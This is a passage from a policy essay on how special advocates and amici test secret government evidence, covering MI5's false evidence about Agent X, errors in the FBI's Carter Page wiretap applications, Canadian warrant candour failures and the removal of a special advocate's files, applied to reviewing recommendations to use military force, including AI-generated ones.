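Farbey (2026), in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, had to decide how much of the closed material to open before the main hearing. Under the 2013 Act she had no choice about national security material, but for material kept secret for other reasons, such as a risk of harm to a witness, she had to weigh openness against the harm herself. The inquiry's lawyers wanted her to follow their chair's view of what should stay secret. She was willing to respect his knowledge of the evidence, but held that she could not leave the fairness of proceedings in her own court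 to him.

This gives judges more control over secrets that do not concern national security, but it made no difference in the officer's case. Farbey weighed the competing interests and refused to disclose anything more to him. She also refused to let his lawyers read the evidence on a promise not to tell him about it, because they might reveal something through their body language or by falling silent at the wrong moment. A former senior officer would be more likely than most people to work out what that meant.

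Some evidence had already come out without a ruling, because the families' special advocates had agreed summaries of some of the closed material with the inquiry. The officer may now use those summaries in his own case. A count of hearings won would miss this useful work. The officer's own special advocates supported his requests and lost, at least in the open part of the judgment.

Farbey thought special advocates could manage without detailed instructions because the claim is mainly about fair procedure. As in *Tariq*, that argument would be much weaker if the court had to decide what someone did, such as who fired a shot. The families' own court claims, which challenge the military police investigation of the killings, are on hold until the inquiry finishes.

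### Strikes that no special advocate examined

In all these cases the special advocates dealt with a policy, a leaked list, or strikes and raids that had already happened. None of them examined the intelligence for a particular strike while somebody could still cancel it.

An RAF drone strike in Syria killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff, on 21 August 2015. It also killed two other men, one of them British. David Cameron, the prime minister, told MPs about two weeks later that Khan had been planning attacks in Britain and that the strike was an act of self-defence, but no court had tested that claim before the strike.

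Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material, investigated the strike afterwards and reported in 2017 that Khan had posed a very serious threat. The committee could read what the agencies knew about him, but the government refused to show it key papers that had gone to ministers. It therefore could not check whether ministers had received a fair account of the intelligence, or assure the public that it had the full facts about how they authorised the strike. An approver's tester would need to see both the intelligence and the papers based on it.

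In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a federal judge to bar the government from killing his son Anwar, an American cleric in Yemen, unless he posed an imminent threat that nothing else could stop. Judge John Bates dismissed the case without having to decide one of the government's arguments, that it would expose state secrets. He held that the father had no right to sue on his son's behalf, and that the decision whether to kill Anwar belonged to the political branches of government. An American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in September 2011. Nobody had challenged the evidence against him in court, though it may have been strong.

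Two journalists sued in 2017 because they believed the United States had put them on a list of people to kill. Ahmad Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera in Pakistan, had appeared in leaked slides about SKYNET, an American intelligence programme that used machine learning to search phone records for possible terrorists. His job involved meeting militants, which could explain why his phone records looked suspicious. Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had not plausibly shown that being picked out by SKYNET led to a place on the list. The government held any documents that could have shown a connection.

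Collyer let the other journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue. He was an American working in Syria who said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes. The government then claimed that whether he was on any list was a state secret. American courts can exclude evidence on that ground, much as British courts do under public interest immunity, and must dismiss the case if it cannot go on without the evidence. Collyer dismissed Kareem's case in 2019. An appeal court later ended it on the different ground that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the strikes. Collyer had read the government's classified explanation, but no lawyer acting in Kareem's interests had seen it.

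## What happens when the agency withholds or misstates the evidence?

Like Judge Collyer in Kareem's case, special advocates and amici see only what the government gives them. The agency whose evidence they test searches its own files, decides which documents are relevant and writes the statement that explains them. If it holds ten reports about a man and hands over only the seven that incriminate him, an advocate or amicus can examine those seven thoroughly and never learn that the other three exist.

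The main protection is the duty of candour, which requires the state to tell the court everything relevant, including what hurts its own case. It matters most when the other side is absent, because nobody else can correct a mistake. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's rules also require the government to correct a false statement as soon as it discovers one. In Britain, witnesses sign a statement of truth, and lying in one can be contempt of court, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. But the duty of candour works only if the officials who know the facts check their records and pass on what they find. In recent years, officials in Britain, the United States and Canada have failed to do this.

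### MI5 and Agent X

X was a violent neo-Nazi and an MI5 informant. In late 2021 the BBC planned to name him and report that he had abused two women and that, to terrorise and control one of them, known as Beth, he had told her he worked for MI5. The Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the report, and special advocates represented the BBC's interests in the closed part of the case.

MI5 normally refuses to confirm or deny that anyone is an agent. Confirming it could get the agent killed. If MI5 issued denials for people who were not agents, a refusal to comment would identify those who were. A deputy director, known in court as Witness A, stated in January 2022 that MI5 had followed this policy when it spoke to the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone in June 2020.

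That was false. According to *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025), MI5's head of communications had phoned De Simone and told him that X was an agent, hoping to persuade him to leave X out of a programme. The two men spoke nine times, once for 45 minutes. The officer also broke the policy in the case of five other people De Simone was investigating.

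The false statement helped persuade the judge to allow a closed procedure. If MI5 had already told the BBC who X was, it had much less reason to exclude the BBC's lawyers from discussions of X's identity. The government later argued that the statement had not determined whether the BBC could name X, and the judges agreed. The BBC has not asked the court to lift that part of the injunction.

### What the special advocates could find out

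The special advocates, Zubair Ahmad and Dominic Lewis, saw the problem almost immediately. On 13 February 2022 they asked for MI5's notes of its conversations with De Simone. The government replied two days later that there were none. It added that MI5 must have kept to its policy, because someone would have recorded any exception and the BBC had not mentioned one.

This was poor reasoning, since a missing record is a reason to be less sure of what somebody said. The special advocates wrote back the next day with eleven more questions. They asked what searches MI5 had done, how confident Witness A was, and whether the person who had actually spoken to De Simone could make a statement. The judge allowed the closed procedure that same day, before they had an answer.

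The answers arrived on 24 February, five days before the main hearing. According to these, MI5 had not searched for notes because the officer said he had made none, it had no policy of recording every call with a journalist, and a statement from the officer was unnecessary. In fact, MI5's media policy required staff to write up all contacts with journalists, and the officer later told investigators that he had "almost certainly" made notes.

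So the special advocates found the weak point and asked sensible questions about it. They thought, from the documents of the time, that MI5 had probably told De Simone about X. They might have persuaded the judge to order more disclosure or to hear from the officer, but they had very little time, MI5 had flatly denied it, and they could not search MI5's files themselves.

The special advocates also could not talk freely to De Simone, the BBC's reporter, who had a recording of one of the calls. He had already said in an open statement that Witness A's account did not match his memory "in various respects". If he had explained which respects, he might have shown in 2022 that MI5's evidence was untrue. But the whole exchange was closed, so he did not know what the special advocates were asking or that MI5 was relying on his silence.

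### What the watchdog found

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects MI5's use of agents, had access that the special advocates lacked. In August 2022 its inspectors read the file on X and found a record authorising the head of communications to tell De Simone, if necessary, that X was an agent. In February 2023 they drafted a report concluding that the head of communications had done so.

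MI5 told the inspectors that they were wrong. In December 2023 the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, still thought MI5 had broken its policy, and MI5 took no steps to tell the High Court about his view while he held it. The final report in March 2024 accepted MI5's denial. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reports that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) told the BBC that MI5 had misled IPCO.

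MI5 then relied on the false evidence in another case, which Beth had brought against it in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over its handling of X. In June 2024 the tribunal let MI5 continue refusing to confirm that X was an agent, partly because it believed that the agency had gone to "extensive lengths" to protect the policy. Beth challenged that decision in the High Court, where MI5 relied on the same evidence.

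Carr and colleagues pointed out that the special advocates and the watchdog had both reached roughly the right conclusion, but neither could pursue it once MI5 denied it. Giving an inspector access to files therefore isn't enough if the agency can persuade him to discount what he has read. Interviewing De Simone or asking for his notes would probably have settled the matter.

### The recording and the investigations

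De Simone told MI5 in November 2024 that he was going to report that its evidence was false. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by all of it and invited him to prove his claim. On 13 December they listened to the recording at the BBC. Five days later they warned the judge that the evidence might be wrong.

MI5 ordered an internal investigation and, with the Home Secretary, commissioned an external one from Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service. The investigators in both cases blamed mistakes and poor memory and found no deliberate attempt to mislead the court. They had not asked De Simone for his account before reaching that conclusion, and they looked at his additional recordings and messages only afterwards.

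The special advocates were more successful this time. MI5 had given the court an open version of Jones's report and assured it that this was a fair account of the closed one. The special advocates asked for the closed version, and the government opposed them until Mr Justice Chamberlain indicated that he would probably order disclosure. The open version had left out IPCO's investigation altogether, including the fact that the commissioner had once believed MI5 was wrong.

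On 2 July 2025, the court found that MI5 had misled the High Court, the tribunal, the special advocates and the commissioner, and that nobody could rely on the conclusions of the two investigations. The judges wanted a new, independent investigation before they decided whether to begin contempt proceedings. They praised the special advocates, De Simone and the BBC for bringing the facts to light. The special advocates deserved that praise, but they could press their original question successfully only after De Simone had produced his recording.

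The tribunal agreed with the High Court four weeks later. Its president called for "unannounced inspections" of public bodies in future cases to test whether they were telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025). In September the Prime Minister directed the watchdog, IPCO, to investigate, and its deputy commissioner, Sir John Goldring, took charge. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025), a December letter to the Attorney General, records that Goldring's team had sought and reviewed a great many documents that neither the High Court nor the tribunal had received.

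Goldring's conclusions, summarised in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), were much harsher than those of the earlier investigators. The head of communications had known throughout that he had told De Simone about X, and others in MI5 knew too, but they let a false account become accepted. Nobody had properly authorised him to depart from the policy. Officers had broken their duty of candour, and MI5's lawyers had never explained this duty to the people whose information went into the witness statements, because they assumed everyone already understood it. Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026) adds that Goldring accused one senior officer of repeated "lies" and found that a second had misrepresented what he had been told.

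MI5 apologised to Beth and paid her compensation in 2026 to settle her claim, and the Home Secretary promised tighter oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). But on 3 November the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its head or any individual officer would not be in the public interest. The judges left open a criminal case if the police think they have enough evidence to send to prosecutors (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

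In *Spies and judges*, Green calls the decision depressing. He is unconvinced by the court's argument that a fine would take money away from fighting terrorism, since courts fine water companies that could have spent the money preventing pollution. He gives more weight to two other reasons: the findings against MI5 are disputed, and a court cannot punish people simply by adopting another investigator's conclusions. He also doubts that prosecutors will see a public interest in a case after the judges have said there is none.

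The judges' caution about relying on Goldring is reasonable, because a person facing prison should be able to contest the evidence in court. But an officer who knows that his agency has given false evidence now has less reason to fear punishment for keeping quiet.

### The applications to wiretap Carter Page

In the American case, the FBI failed most seriously by leaving out facts. In 2016 and 2017, it filed four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, whom it described as a suspected agent of Russia. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications.

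Another government agency had told the FBI that Page had been its approved contact for several years, and that he had told it about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI used his relationship with one of those officers as evidence against him without mentioning what the agency had said. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. When the FBI interviewed Steele's main source in January 2017, the source contradicted parts of the reports. The last two applications described the source as truthful and cooperative but left out the contradictions.

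Before the final application, an FBI agent asked whether Page had ever been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email to state that Page had not been. Clinesmith pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received a year's probation. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the wiretap, but he also did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors. The Justice Department later told the court that at least the last two applications lacked enough evidence.

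The court never appointed an amicus, since wiretapping a suspected Russian agent raised no new legal question. An amicus might have asked how Steele's source knew what he claimed to know, but would have had no reason to ask about Page's contact with the other agency, because the application didn't mention it. Horowitz's staff learned of the contact because they could read the FBI's records. They examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people.

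### An audit of the wrong file

Horowitz then checked whether the Page applications were unusual. Since 2001 the FBI had required agents to keep a "Woods file", which should contain a document supporting each factual statement in an application. Horowitz's auditors chose 29 applications from eight FBI field offices and asked for the files.

The FBI could not find the files for four of the 29 applications. The auditors reported in March 2020 that all of the other 25 contained apparent errors or statements that the file did not properly support. These applications averaged about 20 problems each, and the worst had about 65. The government reviewed the 29 applications itself and told the court about 209 errors, of which it considered only four material. In his final report in 2021, Horowitz counted more than 400 breaches of the Woods procedures in the same 29 applications and reported that files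 were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

Many of the errors counted in these figures were minor, such as a wrong date or a misspelled name, and errors like these do not put an innocent person under surveillance. That makes the figures less alarming, although the government was judging its own mistakes when it decided that only four mattered.

More seriously, the audit could not show how often agents had left out something important, although it was a good test of the FBI's record-keeping. A Woods file is meant to support what the application already states. If an agent leaves out a fact that helps the target, the file can still be complete and every statement in the application correct. The FBI could have kept a perfect Woods file on Page without including anything about his dealings with the other agency.

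A tester who receives a bundle of documents prepared to justify a strike would be in the auditors' position. She could confirm that an intercept contains the words the recommendation relies on, but she wouldn't learn about an intercept that weighs against the strike unless somebody had put it in the bundle or let her look in the underlying files.

In January 2020, after the harm was done, Judge James Boasberg of the surveillance court appointed an amicus, David Kris, to assess the FBI's proposed reforms. Kris was a former head of the Justice Department's national security division. The FBI introduced forms for agents to report information that might weaken the case, and required more checks on the information about informants in applications. The Justice Department's lawyers also began comparing some applications with the FBI's wider case file to look for omissions, which the Woods audit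 could not detect.

In 2024 Congress made the court designate lawyers to analyze in writing each application to wiretap an American or permanent resident and identify any weaknesses in the evidence. They review ordinary factual cases as well as new legal questions, but they still start from the application, so they are more likely to notice that a source's claim is poorly supported than to discover that the source has retracted it.

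### Candour in Canada

Canada's Federal Court approves warrants for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) after hearing only from the government. In a 2020 decision, Justice Patrick Gleeson found that CSIS had supported warrant applications with information it had probably obtained illegally, and had not told the court this. In one operation, it had paid less than 25,000 Canadian dollars over a few years to someone it knew was involved in terrorism. Financing terrorism is a crime in Canada, and at the time the law made no exception for intelligence officers.

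The court learned of the problem because a judge reading an application asked whether the service had acted lawfully. Gleeson then investigated with the help of two security-cleared amici. He found that government lawyers knew about the legal difficulty and had also failed to raise it with the court. He called for an outside review of how the service and its lawyers worked.

The information may have been accurate. But a judge needs to know how an agency obtained its evidence as well as whether it is true, partly because a paid source may have a reason to please whoever pays him. An approver should want to know the same about a source behind a recommendation to use force.

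It was at least the third such finding against the service in seven years. In 2013 Justice Richard Mosley found that it had not told him it would ask allied agencies to intercept the communications of Canadians abroad. He became suspicious after reading the public annual report of the watchdog for Canada's electronic intelligence agency. In 2016, after a watchdog's report alerted the judges, Justice Simon Noël found that the service had for about ten years illegally kept data about people who posed no threat, without properly informing the court.

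### What a tester would need

The withheld or misstated evidence came to light in Britain because a journalist had a recording, in the United States because an inspector could search the files, and in Canada because a judge asked a good question. Someone testing a recommendation to use force cannot count on a recording. De Simone, the British journalist, had taken part in the conversations that MI5 misdescribed, and he was free to publish what he knew once he had persuaded a court, but a man whom an agency wants to kill does not know that anyone is describing him. The tester can always ask good questions, but the Canadian judge's question worked because the application contained a clue, and Ahmad and Lewis got false answers when they asked good questions.

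A tester therefore needs to search the underlying files herself as well as read the agency's bundle. Agencies can fairly object that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and that one case file can hold thousands of documents that have nothing to do with the decision. An approver could reduce both problems by having the tester make a full search in a few cases, chosen without warning, and rely on narrower searches in the rest. Agency staff would then have to prepare every bundle on the assumption that someone might compare it with the file. Sampling won't protect the person named in a recommendation that nobody selected, so the tester should also be able to open the whole file whenever something in a bundle looks odd.

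She also needs to question the people who know the facts. Witness A had not spoken to De Simone, and passed on what the head of communications told him. Carr and colleagues said MI5 should have identified the officers whose memories its statement relied on, in closed evidence if necessary, and stated when they gave their accounts and how sure they were. They said the officers should have read the relevant passage and confirmed it, and MI5 should have disclosed that there were no records and whether anyone had tested what the officers remembered.

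An approver could demand all of this for an important fact in a force recommendation. If an agency reports finding no evidence of civilians in a building, the tester should be able to ask the analyst who looked which databases she searched and what dates the search covered. A manager's assurance that the search was thorough is little better as evidence than Witness A's statement.

The tester would also need to know what happened in earlier cases. IPCO's draft report would have been extremely useful to the special advocates, and Mosley only learned that something was wrong because he happened to read another watchdog's report. In *Al-Libi*, the special advocates could point to searches the government had already made for similar claims. A permanent office of testers could record every statement an agency later corrected and the source or analyst it came from. If an informant's last three reports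 about meetings were wrong, the tester should not have to rediscover this while an aircraft is waiting.

Finally, people who lie must face consequences. Criminal penalties are slow and uncertain, as the contempt decision and Clinesmith's probation suggest. The approver can penalize an agency more quickly by refusing any strike that depends on its word until someone independent has checked its files. Refusing could be dangerous if the threat is real, and an agency that expects this penalty may be more tempted to hide an honest mistake. The approver could reserve the penalty for false statements that the agency knew about and failed to correct, and treat a prompt correction as a reason to trust the agency more.

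## How independent are the advocates of the government they test?

The British government appoints and pays special advocates. It also supplies what they need to catch an agency hiding evidence, which includes a security clearance, a safe for secret papers and staff who are allowed to carry them. Most special advocates are barristers in private practice who regularly argue against ministers and sometimes win. But in January 2026 government staff removed files from the safe of an advocate who had just used them to beat the government in court.

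### Choosing from the government's list

After some of the first detainees refused to cooperate with advocates appointed by the government's own law officers, the House of Commons Constitutional Affairs Committee recommended in April 2005 that excluded parties be allowed to nominate an advocate from a list of lawyers with clearance. The government agreed. The claimant in *Al-Libi*, for example, chose Tim Buley and Rachel Toney. But the Attorney General, whose office appoints the advocates, is among the people and bodies he is suing.

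A prisoner at Guantanamo Bay cannot easily compare London barristers, and will probably rely on his ordinary lawyers to suggest one. The government told Ouseley's review in 2021 that it wanted to discourage those lawyers from helping to choose (UK Human Rights Blog, *Secret Justice Review*, 2021). Without their advice, the right to choose a special advocate would help him much less.

The government also decides who is on the list. The UK Government's *Information for Applicants (Scotland)* (2024) sets out the terms for Scotland. One lawyer from the Advocate General's office and one from the advocates' support office assess the applicants, and the Advocate General, a minister, makes the appointments. Advocates serve for ten years if they perform satisfactorily and keep their "developed vetting", the clearance for regular access to top-secret material. The long term gives them some protection,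 since they don't need a minister's goodwill every year. But an advocate who loses her clearance loses the work, even if the people she represents are satisfied with it. In the United States, judges rather than ministers choose the surveillance court's amici.

Before each British appointment, officials also run a "taint check" to see whether the advocate learned anything in an earlier closed case that she might let slip when she meets the new excluded party. For instance, if she knows that a certain shopkeeper informs for MI5, she may react when the excluded party mentions the shop. Ouseley thought the check was reasonable but did not need to be automatic, and he wanted the law officers to run it. The Ministry of Justice insisted in 2024 on checking every appointment, even an advocate's first.

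Whoever carries out the check must give reasons for an objection, and there is a process for disputes. Even so, the check is most likely to rule out advocates who have done many closed cases, and these advocates know the most about how the agencies behave.

### The support office

The committee also heard in 2005 that advocates needed more help. In response, the government created the Special Advocates' Support Office (SASO), which opened in 2006. Its staff write to the excluded party, prepare and file secret papers, and pass on the advocates' requests to communicate. They deliver closed documents to safes in the advocates' chambers (the offices barristers share) and collect written arguments from the advocates' secure computers.

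Staff at the Special Advocates' Support Office (SASO) work for the Government Legal Department, which also represents ministers and intelligence agencies in the same cases. Tariq, the dismissed immigration officer, argued in the Supreme Court that this made the procedure unfair, but the court disagreed. Lord Mance wrote that SASO operated "for all practical purposes as a separate unit", behind an established barrier that kept its work from the department's other lawyers. He saw no reason to doubt that the arrangements were genuine or effective, and added that if an advocate or a court suspected a gap in the barrier, it would come to light at once. He also agreed with an appeal judge that the system, though imperfect, had the confidence of the judges who used it.

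Mance's conclusion was fair on the evidence he had, since nobody had shown that SASO leaked anything. But a barrier between two teams mainly stops information from crossing, and it doesn't give a SASO employee the confidence to refuse a request from colleagues who act for MI5. The judges' confidence is also a poor guide for an excluded party, who can't watch the advocates at work in closed hearings as the judges can.

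### The dispute over support

Every practising special advocate who had worked on a case under the 2013 Act joined a submission to Ouseley in June 2021. *The Special Advocate* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2023) quotes their complaint that the government kept repeating its commitment to resourcing closed procedures properly. The advocates had few complaints about SASO, which they said was well led and had improved markedly since 2018. They wanted the government to provide more training, proper facilities in Northern Ireland and a searchable database of closed judgments.

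The database matters because closed judgments can contain rulings on the law. If a judge rules in a closed judgment that MI5 must disclose what it has paid an informant, for example, an advocate in a later case can rely on that ruling only if she knows it exists. The government had put paper copies of closed judgments in a library at the Royal Courts of Justice, but lawyers on both sides still depended largely on people's memories. Relying on memory probably favours the government, which takes part in nearly every case, while an individual advocate sees only a few.

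Pay was a smaller grievance, and Angus McCullough, the special advocate in the Yemen cases, mentioned only in passing that rates had not changed since 2001. A paper from the Society of Conservative Lawyers draws the more important distinction, between the unfairness built into closed procedures and the extra unfairness caused by neglecting the advocates.

Parliament required a review of the 2013 Act as soon as practicable after June 2018, but ministers did not appoint Ouseley to conduct it until February 2021. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013* (2021), he finished that December, but the government took until November 2022 to publish his report and its 20 recommendations. He wanted the law officers and the departments involved to decide urgently what support the advocates needed, and he wanted the Ministry of Justice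 to budget for it.

McCullough stopped accepting new appointments in October 2023 but kept his existing cases. On 15 April 2024, 25 advocates told the Attorney General that they would also decline new work because they could not in good professional conscience accept it while the defects remained. They included 16 King's Counsel, the most senior rank of barrister, and made up most of the practising advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) explains that they regarded themselves as the only effective safeguard for excluded parties and did not want to be complicit in a system with known flaws.

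This put pressure on ministers, who cannot rely on sensitive material at a hearing until an advocate is in place. It could also hurt the people the advocates wanted to protect. The legal journalist Rozenberg pointed out that a judge had just made an order that could bring in special advocates for a former civil servant suspected of leaking secrets, and that there might be nobody to take the job.

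The government finally answered Ouseley on 29 May 2024, the last day before Parliament dissolved for an election. It rejected four of his 20 recommendations. Its answers on the advocates' work included these:

| Ouseley's recommendation | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Settle urgently what support advocates need, and budget for it | Promised a SASO office in Northern Ireland and work on more training, without a date or a sum |
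| Create a database summarising closed judgments | Accepted, and added a database of full judgments, but warned that it would take time |
| Write into the rules that advocates can contact the excluded party without going to court if the government agrees | Accepted |
| Recognise a confidential channel between advocates and the excluded party's side | Accepted |
| Let advocates attend settlement talks | Rejected |
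| Allow a new party whose name appears only in the secret part of a case | Rejected, because courts could already do this |
| Give advocates written statements from secret witnesses in Northern Ireland well before the hearing | Rejected, because civil claims there do not normally require such statements |
| Consider new rules to reduce delays in Northern Ireland, especially in cases about the Troubles | Rejected, because new rules would make little difference |

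The agreement about contact had existed informally since 2016. It lets an advocate ask a harmless question without applying to a judge, but she still has to show the question to the government's lawyers first.

McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, called the response profoundly disappointing, partly because several promises had no timetable. He also thought ministers had deliberately avoided consulting the advocates. On 1 July almost every advocate on the list wrote to the Attorney General to complain. Those who had refused new work said they would keep refusing it, and all but one of the others said they were keeping their position under review. Four days later Britain had a new government. McCullough welcomed its Attorney General, Richard Hermer, a barrister with long experience of closed cases, and hoped he would look again at the rejected recommendations.

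There seems to have been no public announcement that the refusal ended, or on what terms. The refusal did not stop closed cases. Al-Libi's advocates took up their roles in mid-2024, and judges went on making declarations. That autumn the government advertised for junior barristers and solicitors with at least five years' advocacy experience to join the panel for England and Wales, according to Counsel's *Inspiring diverse candidates sought for AG's regional panels*. The new members included a barrister from McCullough's chambers, as 1 Crown Office Row's *Jonathan Metzer appointed to Panel of Special Advocates* (2025) announced.

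The advocates got some of what they wanted. In April 2026 the UK Government's *Apply to the Advocate General’s Panel of Northern Ireland Special Advocates* (2026) invited applications from junior lawyers in Northern Ireland, who would work with SASO staff in new premises there. Ministers have also adopted Ouseley's more detailed format for the annual reports on closed procedures. But the report for the year to June 2024 did not appear until February 2026, although Ouseley had suggested that the Act might allow a delay of at most six months. The report published in June 2026 also lacks the annex he had wanted, which would list the support problems the government had solved.

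The panel probably needed new recruits, and they are not necessarily less independent. But recruiting them also weakens a boycott, because the government can continue with advocates who are not taking part. The excluded party may then have fewer experienced advocates to choose from.

### The files in Rachel Toney's safe

Toney had already worked as a special advocate for Abu Zubaydah, another Guantanamo prisoner, who accused British intelligence agencies of complicity in his torture. His claim settled on 17 July 2025. Eight days later she asked SASO to collect some of the secret files on his case from the safe in her chambers. In August an official at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked for all the advocates' files on the case. Nobody collected Toney's, and in November she asked again.

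Toney used the files she still had to win the dispute over disclosure in *Al-Libi*. At the closed hearings on 26 November and 16 December, she and the government's barristers referred to the documents disclosed to Abu Zubaydah's advocates. It was obvious to Chamberlain that she had the files or her notes on them, and nobody objected.

MI6 was less relaxed outside court. On 2 December one of its caseworkers told the government's lawyers that an advocate who was now on another case should not have access to the Zubaydah material. On 14 January SASO told Toney that the government's national security lawyers wanted the material back that day. She replied that she would like to keep it until a hearing on 23 February about the timetable for disclosure, and that if the government disagreed, she might ask Chamberlain to decide.

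After Toney had proposed asking a judge, an MI6 lawyer responded on 19 January that she was keeping secret material without legal basis and that this had damaged the agency's trust in her. The lawyer wanted her to confirm that she had made no unauthorised copies and to have her secure laptop searched. MI6 was also considering whether to refer her to her vetting officer or professional regulator. The next day an MI5 lawyer suggested writing to the Attorney General too, since special advocates hold their appointments at the Attorney General's discretion. Both agencies were discussing reporting her to people who could end her career in closed cases.

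At 2.08 that afternoon a security officer from the Government Legal Department emailed Toney that staff would come later that day for the files, her notes and any digital copies. She replied 23 minutes later that she was out. She did not agree to anyone removing documents that she or other advocates had written, and she asked the staff to come later in the week. The officer had already left and could not read his work email on his phone.

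Three people arrived at Toney's chambers after three o'clock: the security officer, a SASO employee, and a member of the national security team representing the agencies against her. Staff gave the three access to the safe. The visitors took the Zubaydah files and deleted the Zubaydah folder from her laptop. They also took out some files from her separate work as counsel to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but put them back when they realised what they were.

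Toney complained the next morning. The security officer thought that anything an advocate wrote using highly classified material belonged to the department, which could take it back "at any time". On 23 January she was able to look at her notes, but only while security officers watched. Before she arrived, one of them told colleagues that she could have faced prosecution under the Official Secrets Act if she had refused to give up the material.

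Toney and Buley went to the judge. On 6 February, with the government's consent, he ordered the return of everything to her safe and allowed both advocates to use it for the next hearing. He addressed the order to "whichever Crown servant or agent currently holds them", because it was unclear whether SASO or another part of the department had the files.

The head of the department, Susanna McGibbon, apologised to Toney for what she called a collective failure and admitted that staff had acted in haste. But the government took until 25 March to say clearly that Toney had done nothing wrong. Chamberlain had to ask its barrister directly, and the barrister had to take instructions before answering.

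### What the judge found

Al-Libi's lawyers alleged that a search was unlawful and was meant to deprive Toney of papers she was using effectively. His solicitors, Bhatt Murphy, say in *High Court in Guantanamo detainee’s torture claim considers MI6, MI5 and GCHQ* (2026) that the advocates also accused the agencies of seeking an advantage in the case.

Chamberlain did not find that the entry or the seizure was unlawful. Staff at the chambers had let in the visitors, who had not seen Toney's email. The visitors had sealed the papers in tamper-proof bags, and no lawyer for the agencies had read them.

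He also declined to find that MI6 had acted for an improper purpose. MI6 had first asked for the files before anyone there knew Toney was using them in *Al-Libi*, and he accepted that it had general security reasons for objecting to their use in a second case. But he found that MI6's later urgency "flowed directly" from her use of the files. So MI6 wanted to stop her using them, though it believed she had no right to use them.

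He said there had never been any basis for treating Toney as if she had behaved improperly, and he found the security staff's claim to own an advocate's notes troubling. He also said that the collection was needlessly rushed and threatened SASO's independence, and that nobody had thought enough about keeping her confidential papers from the other side or about the files from unrelated cases in the same safe.

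Chamberlain's most serious concern was that an opponent might see an advocate's notes. These can record what the excluded party told her in confidence, which parts of the government's evidence she thinks are weak and what she plans to ask about them. He said it would be grossly unfair if the agencies or their lawyers even saw such notes. He called it "glaringly inappropriate" for someone from the opposing team to have been there while staff went through the safe.

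SASO also failed Toney. It could have explained to MI6 why she needed the files until February, and it should have refused to collect them while she was out or alongside her opponents. Chamberlain recalled that before SASO existed, a single government solicitor supported the advocates and sometimes had to act against the interests of his colleagues' clients. That arrangement had fewer formal protections than SASO, but he said it was robustly independent. Formal structure evidently matters less than whether the person handling MI6's requests is willing to refuse them.

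In *Tariq*, Mance had predicted that any gap in the separation would be discovered immediately. This one was discovered quickly because Toney complained the next day, but the other side's staff had already gone through her safe.

Chamberlain also ruled that a special advocate may use closed documents from one case in another only if the court or whoever supplied them agrees, which will make the advocates' work harder. He acknowledged that advocates had sometimes used what they learned in one case to spot a breach of the duty of candour in another. An advocate might catch false evidence like MI5's about Agent X this way. They can still do this, but unless the government consents, they should ask the court first. The rule is fair to an agency that disclosed its secrets for a single purpose, but asking for permission also warns the agency what the advocate has noticed.

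The government promised new guidance on storing and collecting secret material. Officials were to finish a draft within 21 days of the judgment of 19 June 2026, then give advocates, courts and government bodies, including the intelligence agencies, 28 days to comment. Chamberlain said that, at a minimum, SASO staff should do any collecting. He put off deciding whether the court needed to act further until he had seen the result. On that timetable the final guidance could have been ready soon after early August, but the government does not appear to have published it by early December.

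### Weakening a tester without removing her

Nobody tried to take Toney off the case, but if she had gone into the February hearing without her notes, she could have done much less for Al-Libi, who had chosen her as his advocate. An agency could also weaken a tester of force recommendations without removing the tester. It might question the tester's clearance in a busy week, require notes to stay in the agency's own building, or assign assistants who hope the agency's lawyers will give them their next job. Low pay would weaken the testing more slowly, as experienced people stopped applying.

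Each of these things could also have an innocent explanation. Chamberlain read many internal emails and still did not find that MI6 had acted improperly. An approver with an hour to decide on a strike could not work out why a tester's files have disappeared. The safeguards should therefore work without anyone having to prove a bad motive. If an agency takes the tester's papers or suspends her clearance while she is examining a recommendation, the approver should withhold consent until she has them back or an independent replacement has caught up. Toney waited 17 days for her files and still had time to prepare for her hearing, but a tester whose files came back after the strike would be too late to prevent it.

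The agencies need some part in these decisions because they may be the only ones who know that a tester's cousin works for a foreign intelligence service, or that a building is no longer safe for secret papers. But they could present their evidence about a tester to someone outside the agency, who would decide whether to suspend her. In an emergency, her own support staff could seal the papers and move them somewhere safer without letting the agency read her notes. Those staff should not work for the department that defends the agency or depend on it for promotion.

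A tester must also be able to refuse to work under conditions that make the job pointless. The 25 advocates had some leverage because ministers could not run closed cases without advocates. Testers would have the same leverage only if the rules required a tester's report before an approver could consent. They would lose most of it if the agency could hire more obliging people. The approver should therefore choose the testers, and a body outside the agency should set their pay.

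## What would an advocate need in order to test an AI recommendation to use force?

Even if an approver chose an independent tester, protected her papers and showed her every document behind a recommendation to use force, the tester still might not be able to tell why the system picked one building out of thousands. The staff who run the system may not know either. Some of what she needs is paperwork about sources, which a lawyer can read. For the rest, she would need an engineer and a working copy of the system.

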